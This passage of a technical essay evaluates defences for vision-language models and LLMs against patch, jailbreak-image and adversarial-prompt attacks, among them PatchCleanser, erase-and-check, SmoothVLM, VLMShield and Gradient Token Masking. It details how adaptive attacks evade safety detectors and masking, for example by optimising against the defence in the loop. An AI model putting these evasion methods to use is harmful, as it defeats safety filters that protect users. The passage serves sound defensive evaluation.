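Suppose the attacker can make the model answer "cat" whenever any part of the patch is visible. The first round then gives eight votes for "cat" and one for "dog". The defence keeps the mask that produced "dog" in place and adds each of the nine masks to it in turn. That mask already covers the patch, so the model answers "dog" every time, and the defence returns "dog" despite the first-round majority for "cat".

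The attacker could try to create a false minority prediction by making the model answer "fox" under one of the eight other masks. But the defence then combines that mask with each of the nine masks in turn. One of the nine covers the patch, and the model answers "dog". Because the predictions disagree, the defence discards "fox".

The proof requires only that the model classify the clean picture correctly under every pair of masks. A wrong label then can't win unanimously in the first round, because one mask covers the patch and the model gives the right label. If a wrong label is in the minority, the second round always produces at least one correct answer, so the wrong label is rejected. If a wrong label has the majority, the right label is in the minority and passes the second round.

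Attackers can use their pixels to influence which minority labels the defence examines, but the proof holds however they use that influence. A defence therefore doesn't have to ignore everything the attacker can affect, as long as its safety doesn't depend on a score being right.

Checking the condition requires the clean picture and its correct label. In the example, this means testing nine single masks and 36 pairs, or 45 combinations in all. Agreement on an unknown picture doesn't by itself certify the answer. If the mask that covers the patch also hides the dog's head, the model might answer "cat" under all nine masks. Xiang and colleagues therefore promise nothing about individual pictures in use. They report certified accuracy, the share of labelled test pictures that meet the condition.

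### Voting over strips

In *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021) took nearly the opposite approach, hiding all of the picture except a vertical strip 19 pixels wide and classifying it from that strip. A picture 224 pixels wide has 224 such strips, counting those that wrap round the edge. The classifier predicts a label from each strip, and the most common label is the final prediction.

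A patch m pixels wide can touch at most Δ = m + b − 1 strips of width b. For a 32-pixel patch and 19-pixel strips, that is 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 strips. Each strip the attacker flips can move one vote from the winner to the runner-up, so the result is safe if the winner leads by more than 2Δ votes, which is 100 here. If "dog" has 150 votes and "cat" has 40, the worst possible patch leaves "dog" ahead by 100 to 90. If the count is 140 to 50, the patch could reverse the result.

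The margin doesn't depend on the correct label, so an operator could check it for every incoming picture. A large enough margin proves that the patch didn't change the classifier's answer, though the answer could still be wrong.

The classifier is a vision transformer, which works on image tokens as CLIP does. Salman and colleagues delete the tokens for the hidden areas before the remaining tokens exchange information. This makes each strip quick to process and keeps a patch from affecting strips that don't touch it.

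The table gives results on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, against a square patch covering 2% of the picture. Xiang and colleagues timed pictures one by one, while Salman and colleagues timed them in batches of 1,024, so their times aren't comparable.

| Defence | Accuracy on clean pictures | Certified accuracy | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser, 36 masks | 83.9% | 62.1% | 672 ms |
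| PatchCleanser, fastest setting | 82.7% | 44.3% | 79 ms |
| Strips of 19 pixels | 69.3% | 38.3% | 31 ms |
| Strips of 37 pixels | 73.2% | 38.2% | 57 ms |
| Strips of 19 pixels, every tenth position | 68.3% | 36.9% | 3 ms |

The classifier that Xiang and colleagues used was right 84.8% of the time without a defence, so PatchCleanser reduces accuracy very little for ordinary users. Salman and colleagues' classifier was right 81.8% of the time without a defence and took about 1 ms. Their defence reduced accuracy more, and using the full set of strips was about 33 times slower than the undefended classifier.

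No attacker within the limits can push accuracy below 62.1%. Digital watermarking, which masked pixels by their gradients, got only 13% of pictures right against an informed attacker with a patch of about the same relative size. The classifiers and pictures differed, but the gap in favour of trying every mask is still very large.

Certified accuracy falls as the patch gets larger. With 36 masks, it was 46.1% for a patch 64 pixels wide and 20.5% for one 112 pixels wide, which covers a quarter of the picture. Splitting the same area into two patches also lowers certified accuracy. On 500 test pictures, PatchCleanser certified 63.2% against one patch covering 2% of the picture and 45.8% against two patches covering 1% each. To remove two patches, it must apply masks in pairs, so the classifier must be right with up to four areas hidden.

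### Erasing text

An attacker who adds words to a prompt leaves the original words intact, which makes the proof for text much shorter. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced erase-and-check, which decides whether a prompt is harmful before a language model answers it. In the simplest case, the attacker adds up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request. The defence erases the last token, then the last two, and so on up to 20. It runs a safety filter on all 21 versions, including the full prompt, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

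If the attacker added 12 tokens, the version with those 12 tokens erased is the original request. A filter that recognises the original as harmful will therefore flag the erased version, whatever the 12 tokens were. The certified detection rate is the filter's detection rate on unaltered harmful requests. It was 92% on the 520 AdvBench requests with Llama 2 as the filter, and 100% on 120 of them with DistilBERT, a small model that Kumar and colleagues trained for the task.

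The guarantee only covers added tokens, so it doesn't apply if the attacker rewords the request. Checking more versions of a prompt also makes the filter more likely to reject a harmless one. With up to 20 tokens erased from the end, 97% of safe prompts still passed with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT.

Computation is a bigger problem if the added tokens can be anywhere, because the defence then has to try erasing every combination of tokens up to the limit. DistilBERT took 0.01 seconds per prompt with nothing erased, 4.59 seconds with up to four tokens erased and 28.11 seconds with up to six.

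Kumar and colleagues therefore offer three faster methods. RandEC checks a random sample of the erased prompts, GreedyEC repeatedly erases the token whose removal makes the prompt look most harmful, and GradEC uses the filter's gradients to select tokens to erase. GradEC's approach is quite similar to GTM's. None of the three has a certificate, because the proof depends on checking every erased prompt. RandEC caught more than 90% of attacks while checking 30% of the erased prompts, and GreedyEC caught over 94%. But those attacks were static, since they were designed only to fool the filter and did not account for the erasing.

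### Faint changes to the whole picture

All of these proofs assume the attacker can change only part of the input. If the attacker can alter every pixel slightly, a mask must cover the whole picture to remove the attack. Voting also fails because the change reaches all 224 strips, so the winner would need a lead of more than 448 votes out of only 224. These certificates therefore don't apply to the universal jailbreak images or any other whole-picture attack in the GTM tests.

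Zhang and colleagues found that such attacks depend on a few visual tokens, but they observed this in particular attacks, and a certificate needs a limit that holds for every attack. Even if no attack could use more than five of LLaVA-1.5's 576 visual tokens, a defence would have to try about 519 billion sets of five. Larger masks would each cover many of these sets but would also remove much more of the picture.

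Masking visual tokens also happens too late to contain a patch, because the encoder may already have spread the patch's influence to all 576 tokens. *PatchCURE* (2023) adapts double masking to hide a model's intermediate features instead of pixels. Its proof requires each of those features to depend on only a small area of the picture, and CLIP's output tokens don't meet that condition.

Randomised smoothing can certify predictions against changes to the whole picture, but it works by adding noise. It classifies many noisy copies and returns the most common label. If that label's lead is large enough, no change below a certain total size can alter the result. Total size usually means the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

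The L2 size of a change grows quickly when the change is spread across many values. A picture for LLaVA-1.5 has 336 × 336 × 3 = 338,688 colour values. If each changes by 8/255, the L2 size is 8/255 × √338,688, or about 18.3. A certificate for an L2 size of 1 would allow an even change of less than half a colour step per value, while a fairly ordinary attack uses 8 steps.

### From class labels to free text

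Double masking requires checking whether two outputs agree. This is easy with labels, but a multimodal model might write "A dog is running" under one mask and "There is a dog on the grass" under another. Both are right, but an exact comparison would count them as a disagreement. Comparing their meanings requires another model, which can also make mistakes.

Masks can also hide the thing the user asked about. To defend against a patch covering 2% of the picture, PatchCleanser uses 36 masks, each 64 pixels wide and hiding 8% of the picture. If the user asks about a price and one of the masks covers the price tag, the model can't answer from that view, and there is no certificate for that question. Neo and colleagues usually stopped LLaVA-1.5 from mentioning an object by replacing about 6% of the visual tokens, so masks would probably often prevent certification in this way.

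The 36 answers would also take about two minutes if the model produced them one after another, based on the 3.28 seconds that Zhang and colleagues measured for one undefended answer. GTM takes little longer than a single answer.

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses a separate classifier, called an oracle, to sort answers into categories, which avoids comparing texts directly. The categories might be harmful and harmless, the commands a service robot can carry out, or groups of answers that mean the same thing. Randomised smoothing then works on these categories as it would on ordinary labels, provided there is a limit on how often the oracle is wrong. The paper also derives how the size of the certified change depends on the number of samples, and finds that 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples are enough with little loss.

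This makes certificates for vision-language models possible, but what they guarantee depends on the categories. If the oracle only separates harmful answers from harmless ones, the certificate doesn't cover an image that makes a shopping assistant recommend the wrong product, because the oracle would class both the right and the wrong recommendation as harmless. Finer categories would cover this case but split the votes more ways, making a clear lead harder to get.

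Jain and colleagues (2026) mention work that certifies image encoders and work that certifies prompts for medical vision-language models. In their view, certificates fit single components most naturally, and it remains difficult to certify the whole process of combining image and text, generating an answer and following instructions.

### Random masks

Random masks don't depend on the attacker's pixels either, and they need far fewer runs than an exhaustive set. Suppose an attack needs five particular tokens and the defence drops each token with probability 0.3. All five survive with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If the defence draws ten masks and takes the majority answer, the attack has to survive at least five of them to have a chance, which happens about 2% of the time.

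This changes quickly if the attack has tokens to spare:

| What the attack needs | Survives one draw | Survives at least 5 of 10 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Five particular tokens | 17% | 2% |
| Either of two separate sets of five | 31% | 16% |
| Any five out of seven | 65% | 90% |
| Any five out of ten | 95% | Over 99.9% |

Voting helps the defender when the attack usually fails on a single draw, but it helps the attacker when the attack usually succeeds. Two spare tokens are enough to turn an attack that usually fails into one that usually succeeds.

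Keeping the draw secret doesn't prevent this, because the attacker only needs to know how many tokens the defence tends to drop. The draw still has to be fresh for every picture, because if the software reused the same random seed, anyone with the code could work out the mask.

In *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models Against Patched Visual Prompt Injectors*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence that it is hard for attackers to build this kind of redundancy into an image. Their defence, SmoothVLM, makes several copies of a picture, sets a random share of the pixels in each to zero, and returns an answer that agrees with the majority on whether the attack succeeded. They tested it on 300 attack patches that all worked on the undefended model. With ten copies, attack success rates stayed below 5% on LLaVA-1.5, and they approached zero when enough pixels were masked. Across LLaVA-1.5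 and MiniGPT-4, the defence recovered the meaning of the clean picture in 67.3% to 95.0% of cases.

Sun and colleagues also derive a formula for the probability that the defence works. If each copy stops the attack with probability α, the chance that at least half of N copies stop it is

Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies, the result is 99.4% if α is 0.8, but only 37% if α is 0.4.

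Sun and colleagues call SmoothVLM "certifiable", but it doesn't offer a certificate in the sense that PatchCleanser does. PatchCleanser's condition concerns the clean picture, so it holds for every possible patch. SmoothVLM's α depends on the patch, and they get a high value by assuming that an attack nearly always fails once enough of its pixels are gone. If an attacker makes a more redundant patch, that assumption fails and the guarantee no longer applies.

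Sun and colleagues tested the masking with an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knew how the masking worked and used expectation over transformation (EOT) to optimise the patch over many random masks. They report extremely low success rates, and the optimisation had trouble reaching the loss they associate with a working attack.

This is better evidence than a static test, but I would not put much weight on one failed optimisation. That run's objective was to make all 576 visual tokens resemble those of a target picture, which may well be harder than getting the model to write a particular text. Sun and colleagues argue that EOT would be intractable for an attack aimed directly at the output, because the ordinary attack already takes half an hour and EOT would take at least ten times as long. That estimate starts at five hours, which isn't much for a determined attacker.

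Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that SmoothVLM remains vulnerable to bounded changes across the whole image, because they found adaptive versions of those attacks extremely difficult to stop. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) gives a more optimistic view of randomness in general, reporting that random transformations of the image raised performance under attack from near zero to about the level of models built to be robust. It presents this as a practical defence, a weaker claim than a certificate.

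### Random and exact masking compared

*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) shows how much depends on removing the right tokens. It describes an attack on systems that search a collection of text documents before answering. The attacker plants one document containing malicious instructions and adds about ten optimised tokens so that the search ranks it among the top five results.

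On a set of financial questions, the planted document still reached the top five every time when ten random tokens were masked. Masking exactly the ten optimised tokens reduced its success noticeably. Random masking mostly missed the optimised tokens. In a 100-token document, ten random masks would hit only one of them on average. Five optimised tokens were also often enough for a high success rate, so the attack could often lose several and still work.

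Exact masking was possible only because the experimenters knew which tokens they had added. A defender would have to find them, and Chang and colleagues argue that this is very hard. Many are common words such as "business", and they can go almost anywhere. When the researchers scattered them through the document, the attack still succeeded more than 80% of the time on most of the search models they tried, although its success rate fell to 6% on OpenAI's.

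The trade-off applies to GTM too, but these rates don't, because getting a document into search results is a different task from controlling what a model writes, and visual tokens aren't words. If GTM removed its 5% of visual tokens at random, an attack that needed five particular tokens would survive 0.95⁵, or about 77%, of the time. If GTM's scores picked out even one of the five for removal, the attack would fail. Random masking would have to remove far more of the picture to give the same protection, which is why defenders still use scores that an attacker might be able to influence.

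## How to tell a strong defence from a weak attack

Without a certificate, the evidence that a mask withstands an informed attacker comes from failed attacks. Suppose an adaptive attack on a masked model succeeds in 5% of cases. There may be very few attack images that still work after losing their top tokens, or there may be many and the optimiser got stuck before it found them. The 5% fits both explanations, so telling them apart takes further tests.

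A successful attack shows that a defence can be broken, and anyone can verify it by running the image again, but a failed attack doesn't prove that no better one exists. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" for this reason, and they advise defenders to try as hard as they can to break their own defence once it is finished. Their 2019 checklist covers common evaluation mistakes, each included because checking for it would have exposed a flaw in several evaluations that turned out to be wrong. They also call the list "neither necessary nor sufficient", since a useless defence could pass every check and adversarial training, one of the strongest defences they knew of, doesn't satisfy all of them.

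### Signs that an attack got stuck

Several of the checks compare two attacks when we know in advance which should do better. For example, every image within 32 colour steps of the original is also within 64, so an attacker with the larger perturbation bound can use any image available to an attacker with the smaller one. The success rate should therefore never fall as the bound grows, and if it does, the optimiser is at fault. This happened in the jailbreak tests by Zhang and colleagues, where success on the undefended model dropped from 83% to 68% when the bound doubled from 32 to 64.

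An attack with no bound on how much it can change the image should succeed almost every time. Against a classifier, the attacker can simply replace a picture of a dog with a picture of a cat. A model that writes text has no such guaranteed solution, but the evidence so far suggests that unbounded attacks succeed there too. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) optimised images against dozens of open models whose weights they had. The images jailbroke every model they were optimised against, typically in fewer than 500 steps.

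A mask that blanked every visual token would stop any image attack, even an unbounded one. But a mask limited to 5% of the tokens leaves nearly all of them in place, so if an unbounded attack fails against it, the optimiser is the first thing to suspect. Once unbounded attacks succeed, their success rate is a poor measure of the defence's strength. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting how much the pixels had to change instead.

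An attack can also fail because the tester stopped it too early. Testers usually check for this by doubling the number of steps. If the success rate rises, the first figure was too low, and the tester should keep adding steps until the rate levels off. Attacks on ordinary image classifiers with a bound of 8/255 generally level off within 100 to 1,000 steps, but in some cases attackers have needed a million. Carlini and colleagues think few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

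Restarts matter because a run from a different starting point may avoid the place where the last one got stuck. Since the mask can change at every step, the attack should save the best image it has found and submit that instead of the final one.

An attacker with gradients can do everything that an attacker without them can, so if a gradient-free attack does better, the gradients are probably misleading and the gradient attack can be improved. Some gradient-free methods estimate the gradient from small random changes to the input, as Tramèr and colleagues did against k-Winners-Take-All. The Boundary Attack, which needs only the final label, starts from an image that already fools the classifier and moves it closer to the original, rejecting any step that breaks the attack. A cruder check is to try thousands of random noise patterns, which should hardly ever succeed where the optimiser failed.

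These methods are slow, and Carlini and colleagues say that more than 100,000 queries is not unusual. At GTM's 3.5 seconds per answer, 100,000 queries would take about four days for a single image, although scoring the target output directly would be quicker than generating whole answers. Testing a small sample of images is still worthwhile, because even a few successes where the gradient attack failed would show a problem.

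Comparing gradient-based attacks with gradient-free ones can mislead in two cases here. Random defences tend to disrupt gradient-free attacks too, so the failure of such an attack on a random mask is not good evidence that the defence is strong. Gradients are also unreliable on text even without a defence, so a text attack that does better without them doesn't show that the defence is obscuring its gradients.

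Finally, an adaptive attack should do at least as well as images transferred from the undefended model. This check is especially good for token masking because the defended and undefended models have the same weights. If transferred images break 10% of masked cases and the adaptive attack breaks only 4%, the attacker would have done better by ignoring the defence. The obvious fix is to start the adaptive search from the transferred images. Carlini and colleagues recommend transferring high-confidence images. For a token mask, that means continuing to optimise after the target output first appears, so that the attack still works if masking weakens it.

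### Adding the mask one piece at a time

When an adaptive attack fails, it helps to know which part of the defence stopped it. Carlini and colleagues suggest attacking versions of the system with components removed, and fixing a random defence to a single draw before restoring the randomness. The same idea gives a sequence of tests for a token mask:

1. Set the masking budget to zero. The attack should now match its success rate on the undefended model. If it doesn't, the attack code has a bug.
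2. Blank a fixed 5% of the tokens, the same ones every time. The gradient is exact in this case, so failure would suggest that the attack really does suffer from having fewer tokens.
3. Choose the tokens with the defence's own rule, but only once, from the starting picture, and hold the mask still while optimising.
4. Recompute the mask at every step, as the real defence would.

Suppose the attack succeeds 95% of the time in the first test, 90% in the second and third, and 10% in the last. The attack then works with fewer tokens but usually fails when the mask changes in response to it. Either the defence keeps finding the tokens that matter, or the optimiser can't handle the sudden changes in the mask. Running the attack for longer, averaging over nearby images and using smoother approximations of the mask would help to show which. If the success rate instead dropped to 10% in the second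 test, smoothing the gradients wouldn't help.

A new attack also needs testing on a defence known to be weak. Otherwise a tester might invent an attack that can't beat any defence and take its failure as evidence that the defence being evaluated is strong.

### VLMShield's adaptive test

A recent adaptive test shows how useful these checks can be. *VLMShield* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that blocks suspicious inputs before they reach the model. CLIP converts the picture and the prompt into 768 numbers each, and a small three-layer network uses all 1,536 to classify the input as harmless or malicious. In each of the paper's static test sets, at most 2.13% of the attacks got past the detector.

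For the adaptive test, the attacker knows the detector completely and minimises a combined objective:

L = (1 − λ) · L_adv + λ · L_evade, where L_evade = −log P(harmless).

L_adv falls as the model becomes more likely to give a harmful answer. L_evade falls as the detector assigns a higher probability to the input being harmless. L_evade is 4.6 when that probability is 1%, and 0.7 when it reaches the 50% needed for the input to pass the detector. The attacker ignores the detector at λ = 0 and optimises only for evading it at λ = 1.

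| What the attacker optimises | λ | Gets past the detector | Draws a harmful answer | The two rates multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | 0 | 0.98% | 100% | 0.98% |
| Picture | 0.5 | 3.21% | 42.62% | 1.37% |
| Picture | 1 | 5.04% | 13.17% | 0.66% |
| Picture and text | 0 | 1.63% | 100% | 1.63% |
| Picture and text | 0.5 | 4.83% | 42.74% | 2.06% |
| Picture and text | 1 | 6.02% | 12.37% | 0.74% |

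Qi and colleagues conclude that an attack can evade the detector only by becoming less harmful. The falling share of harmful answers fits this, but the rows for λ = 1 are suspicious. There the attacker tries only to get the input past the detector, yet succeeds just 5% or 6% of the time. The detector accepts at least 96% of harmless prompts, so an attacker who could change the whole input would almost always succeed. The optimiser may have been weak, or the perturbation bound, which limits visible changes, may have been very tight. Plotting the evasion rate against that bound would show which.

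The paper's error analysis makes a weak optimiser seem more likely. The HADES images that got past the detector in the static test differed from clean ones by less than 2/255. If changes that small can sometimes get an image past the detector, an attacker with the detector's weights should succeed much more often. The text attacks used GCG for 500 steps with 512 candidates per step, the method's original settings according to Nasr and colleagues. Carlini and colleagues warn that default settings come from tests on older defences and may work poorly against a new one.

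The best attack also used no gradients. It hid one harmful passage among 99 harmless ones, got past the detector 8.73% of the time and had a combined success rate of 3.82%. The comparison with the optimised attacks is imperfect because this attacker could add far more text. Even so, the maximum of 1.41% in the paper's introduction is too low, as is the 2.06% in the table above.

Multiplying the evasion rate by the harmful-answer rate is another weak point. Qi and colleagues define the harmful-answer rate over inputs in general. If that includes inputs the detector blocks, the multiplication assumes that evasion and harmfulness are unrelated, which contradicts their conclusion. Suppose 5% of attacks evade the detector and 20% would draw a harmful answer. The product is 1%, but the share that do both could be anywhere from 0% to 5%. Counting the attacks that do both would remove the assumption.

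None of this makes VLMShield a bad detector, and it was tested against an attack designed with full knowledge of it, which is a much better test than most of the defences above have had. The attack's combined objective is also a good template for testing masking defences, where the second term could penalise reliance on tokens that the mask would remove.

### Attackers without the weights

Most companies keep their commercial models' weights private, so a defender might argue that attacks requiring full access are irrelevant. Results from Schaeffer and colleagues partly support this argument. The researchers optimised images against single models and groups of eight, then tested them on other models. The images had almost no effect on those models, even when they shared an image encoder or a language model with an attacked model. Attacking eight models at once took about as many steps as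 attacking one, but the resulting images didn't transfer any better.

In these experiments, attack images transferred only between models that were nearly copies of each other. In one test, four models began with identical parts, including the same random starting values in the layer connecting the image encoder to the language model, and differed only in how much extra data they were trained on. An image built against the first raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the attacked model. An image built against a model after one pass through its training data had lost most of its effect by the third pass. But an image built against eight very similar models together worked almost perfectly on most of the near-copies held out from the attack.

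An attack image transferred from another model is a poor test of a masking defence unless the tester also tries it on the target model without the mask. If the image usually fails there too, as in the OOD-VTP test, the difference between the models protects the user, and the mask can add very little.

Secrecy protects an operator less when the product is built on an open model, because the attacker can download a closely related model and perhaps train several more. The failure of attacks to transfer also doesn't rule out attacks that rely on queries, and it may not last. Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim that transfer attacks are impossible. They suspect that an image can vary in so many ways that it overfits to the attacked model, and that attackers may need to constrain it more. UltraBreak's random shifts and noise penalty already do something similar.

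### A protocol for masking defences

The checks above can tell a tester that an attack is too weak. A convincing test of a mask also needs a plan that makes it hard to overlook a better one:

1. State the attacker's goal, perturbation bound, access and knowledge before running anything. For a mask, that includes whether the attacker knows the user's prompt and the distribution of any random choices.
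2. Run the whole defence at every step of the attack and recompute the mask each time. Measure success by putting the finished picture through the complete system from the beginning.
3. Try several objectives. One could force an exact output, another could accept any harmful answer, and a third could add a term for the token scores. An attack that fails on one objective may work on another.
4. Try several stand-in gradients, including a frozen mask, a smooth mask and BPDA's pretence that the mask changes nothing. These should be real alternatives, since Carlini and colleagues see little value in a long table of nearly identical attacks.
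5. Report ordinary accuracy at the same masking budget, with the same replacement for the masked tokens. A defence could otherwise take credit for the protection of a large budget and the accuracy of a small one. Detectors have the same problem with their thresholds. When Qi and colleagues made VLMShield stricter by moving its threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, the share of harmless MM-Vet prompts it accepted fell from 96% to 84%.
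6. Publish the code and the exact model. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the 2018 defences as they did testing them, according to Carlini and colleagues.

The attacks also have to stay within the defence's stated limits. If a defence is claimed to stop only faint pixel changes, an attacker who writes instructions across the picture in large letters has found a practical problem but hasn't disproved the claim.

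### Counting successes

An attacker needs only one method to work, so a case should count as broken if any attack breaks it. Suppose attack A breaks pictures 1, 2 and 3 out of ten, and attack B breaks pictures 3, 4 and 5. Each attack has a success rate of 30%, but an attacker who can try both breaks five pictures, or 50%. In symbols, with f equal to 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the figure to report is

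(1/N) · Σ over cases x of [the largest f(a, x) over all attacks a],

which is never lower than the rate of the best single attack.

The share of prompts broken by at least one of several attacks can be much larger than the share broken by the best single attack. Qi and colleagues report combined rates for four optimised attacks at three values of λ each, and the highest of the twelve is 2.06%. If all twelve used the same prompts, and we take the multiplied rates at face value, the share broken by at least one is between 2.06%, if the successes overlap completely, and 14.65%, if they never overlap. An attacker who can check the results privately could try all twelve and succeed on every prompt that any of them breaks.

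Small samples also give imprecise estimates of an attack's success rate. If an attack never succeeds in n independent cases, the 95% upper limit on its true success rate is about 3/n. That is 6% for 50 cases and 1% for 300, so to claim a rate below 1%, a defender needs at least 300 cases with no successful attack. An observed success rate of 20% is compatible with a true rate between about 13% and 29% if it comes from 100 cases, and between about 17% and 24% if it comes from 500.

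These intervals assume independent cases, which is doubtful for universal images. If a tester optimises one image and tries it on 110 prompts, the results show how well that image works across prompts, but a second image might do far better or worse, depending on luck in the optimisation. Testing ten images on 110 prompts each would be much more informative than testing one image on 1,100.

Randomness in the model's answers adds further noise. Schaeffer and colleagues found that drawing new answers was enough to move success rates by about 10 percentage points in either direction across many models, even with ordinary pictures. They also reran an example that Niu and colleagues had published as a successful transfer to LLaVA, and the model gave almost the same harmful answer with no image at all. These results are another reason to also run every case with a clean picture or no picture, and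 preferably to draw several answers.

When another model judges the answers, its mistakes go into the success rate as well. Let m be the share of real successes that the judge misses and w the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Then

true rate = (reported rate − w) / (1 − m − w).

If a judge misses 10% of successful attacks (m) and wrongly counts 3% of failed ones as successes (w), a reported success rate of 5% means a true rate of about 2.3%, and a reported 80% means about 89%. A reported 3% could consist entirely of the judge's mistakes. Qi and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to err on the side of caution and to treat controversial political topics as unsafe, so w may be fairly high in their test. Niu and colleagues counted any answer that didn't open with a stock refusal as a success, so an image could succeed by making the model write nonsense.

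Estimating m and w requires people to label a sample of the answers. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand to rule out any that exploited flaws in the scoring. This removes false successes, which is enough to support a claim that a defence was broken. A claim that a defence held also requires checking the attacks scored as failures, because a harmful answer that the judge missed would make the defence look better than it is.

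## What happened when Gradient Token Masking was attacked with full knowledge

In an appendix to their paper, Zhang and colleagues attacked GTM themselves, with complete knowledge of how it scores and masks tokens. Their best attack drew harmful answers to 19% of requests with a perturbation bound of 32/256, and to 32% with a bound of 64/256. Static images with the same bounds had succeeded on 0.91% and 0% of requests, respectively. GTM still more than halved the attacker's success rate. However, the attacks left out several standard improvements, so an attacker who used them would probably succeed more often.

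Zhang and colleagues tried three strategies, and two produced working attacks. They used the jailbreak task from their main experiments, in which one universal image has to work on harmful requests it was not trained on. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers using HarmBench's method. They tested two limits on changes to the image, which let each colour value move by up to an eighth or a quarter of its range.

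### Penalising high scores

The first strategy tries to make the attack depend less on the tokens that GTM will remove. The attacker minimises

L₁ = L_CE + λ · R, where R = (1/k) · Σ sᵢ, summed over the k tokens with the highest scores.

L_CE is the ordinary attack loss, which falls as the target answer becomes more likely. GTM gives token i the score sᵢ, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Zhang and colleagues hoped that a lower R would spread the attack over more visual tokens. They tried several values of λ and reported the most successful one.

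However, R can fall without the attack spreading at all. Suppose a picture has four visual tokens and GTM masks two:

| Scores | Penalty R | Share of the total score held by the top two |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 4, 1, 1 (start) | 5 | 83% |
| 3, 2, 0.5, 0.5 (every score halved) | 2.5 | 83% |
| 3, 3, 3, 3 (scores evened out) | 3 | 50% |

Halving every score lowers the penalty more than evening the scores out does. But GTM chooses which tokens to mask only by rank, so it still masks the same two tokens after the halving. A penalty on the top tokens' share of the total score would avoid this problem.

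L_CE is also computed on the model without the mask, so the objective doesn't measure whether the attack still works after masking. An attacker could reach a very low L₁ with an image that GTM stops completely.

Minimising R directly requires computing the gradient of a gradient. The extra computation doesn't look like much of an obstacle, since Zhang and colleagues ran their experiments on four RTX 4090s, which are consumer graphics cards.

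### Masking at every step

The second strategy is a defence-in-the-loop attack. At each step, the attacker does the following:

1. Compute GTM's score for every visual token in the current image.
2. Mask the top k tokens, exactly as GTM would.
3. Compute the attack loss from what remains.
4. Work backwards through the surviving tokens and adjust the pixels.

Scoring the tokens takes one forward and one backward pass, and the attack loss takes another of each. Each attack step should therefore take roughly twice as much compute as a step against the undefended model, which an attacker can easily handle.

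The gradient in step 4 treats the current mask as fixed, so it ignores how a masked token could contribute to the attack if it dropped out of the top 5%. BPDA, which Chiang and colleagues used to break digital watermarking, would let masked tokens contribute to the gradient. None of the three strategies uses BPDA, though trying it on GTM would take only a small change to the code.

Zhang and colleagues call the second strategy an "aggressive worst-case evaluation" because the attacker knows both the scoring rule and the masking procedure. The label fits what the attacker knows, but a worst-case evaluation also requires a strong optimiser.

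### The soft mask

The third strategy replaces the hard mask with a smooth one based on a sigmoid, so the gradient includes each pixel's effect on the mask. It failed completely, as the loss did not decrease meaningfully in 10,000 steps and the optimisation was unstable. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the gradient from the soft mask conflicts with the gradient the attack needs.

They may be right about the conflict, but the failure is very weak evidence about GTM. The smooth mask m̃ⱼ has a cutoff c and a setting T that controls how gradually it changes. If c is far above every score, every m̃ⱼ is close to 1 and the model is practically undefended, so the ordinary attack should work. If T is tiny and c is just below the top 5% of scores, nearly every m̃ⱼ is 0 or 1 and has almost no slope. The attack then becomes the second strategy, which also works. If the optimiser makes progress at both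 extremes but not in between, the likely cause is a poor choice of c or T, or a bug.

An attacker could start with a high cutoff and lower it gradually, keeping the attack working along the way. Another option is to use the real mask on the forward pass and weight the troublesome part of the gradient:

mⱼ · (∂eⱼ/∂p) + μ · eⱼ · (∂m̃ⱼ/∂p).

Setting μ = 0 gives the second strategy. If the two terms conflict, a small μ should limit the damage while still giving the attacker some information about how the mask will change.

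### The success rates

Zhang and colleagues ran the first two strategies for 1,000 gradient steps each. The counts in brackets are based on an assumed total of 110 test cases, which is consistent with every percentage in the table.

| Setting | Bound of 32/256 | Bound of 64/256 |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.73% (91) | 68.18% (75) |
| GTM, static attack | 0.91% (1) | 0.00% (0) |
| GTM, penalty on high scores | 4.55% (5) | 26.36% (29) |
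| GTM, masking at every step | 19.09% (21) | 31.82% (35) |

The attack success rate rose from 0% in the static test to 31.82% when the attack was adapted, which means that most of the protection GTM appeared to give depended on the attacker not knowing about it. This effect is easy to miss because the appendix's table leaves out the static results, which come from the main jailbreak experiments. Compared with 68.18%, a rate of 31.82% looks like a partial success for the defence.

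Chance can't explain an increase from 0 cases to 35. A lenient judge probably doesn't explain it either, because the same judging method found at most one success among the static attacks on GTM. The exact rates are much less certain. With 110 independent cases, the 95% interval for the second strategy is about 13% to 27% at the smaller bound and 24% to 41% at the larger one. If each rate comes from a single universal image, another run of the optimiser could produce a rate outside these ranges.

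Masking at every step clearly worked better than the penalty at the smaller bound, but at the larger bound they differed by only six cases, too few to say which is stronger.

An attacker can try both images. If we count a request as broken when either image works, the combined rate at the larger bound is between 32%, if the image made with the penalty breaks no new requests, and 58%, if no request is broken by both images. It would be about 50% if success with one image were unrelated to success with the other, but some requests are probably easier for both images, so the true rate is likely lower. At the smaller bound, the combined rate is between 19% and 24%. Zhang and colleagues could find the exact rates from their existing results by listing which requests each image broke.

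### How much protection remains

Zhang and colleagues conclude that GTM "retains some defensive effectiveness" against an informed attacker. That is correct for the attacks they ran, since even the upper ends of the intervals, 27% and 41%, are well below the undefended rates.

Dividing the adaptive rate by the undefended rate gives one measure of the loss. The second strategy recovered 23% of the undefended attack's success at the smaller bound and 47% at the larger one. But the undefended rate behind the 47% is unreliable, because the undefended attack did worse at the larger bound than at the smaller one. With a better optimiser, the undefended rate at 64/256 would be at least 83%, which would lower the ratio from 47% to 38% or less.

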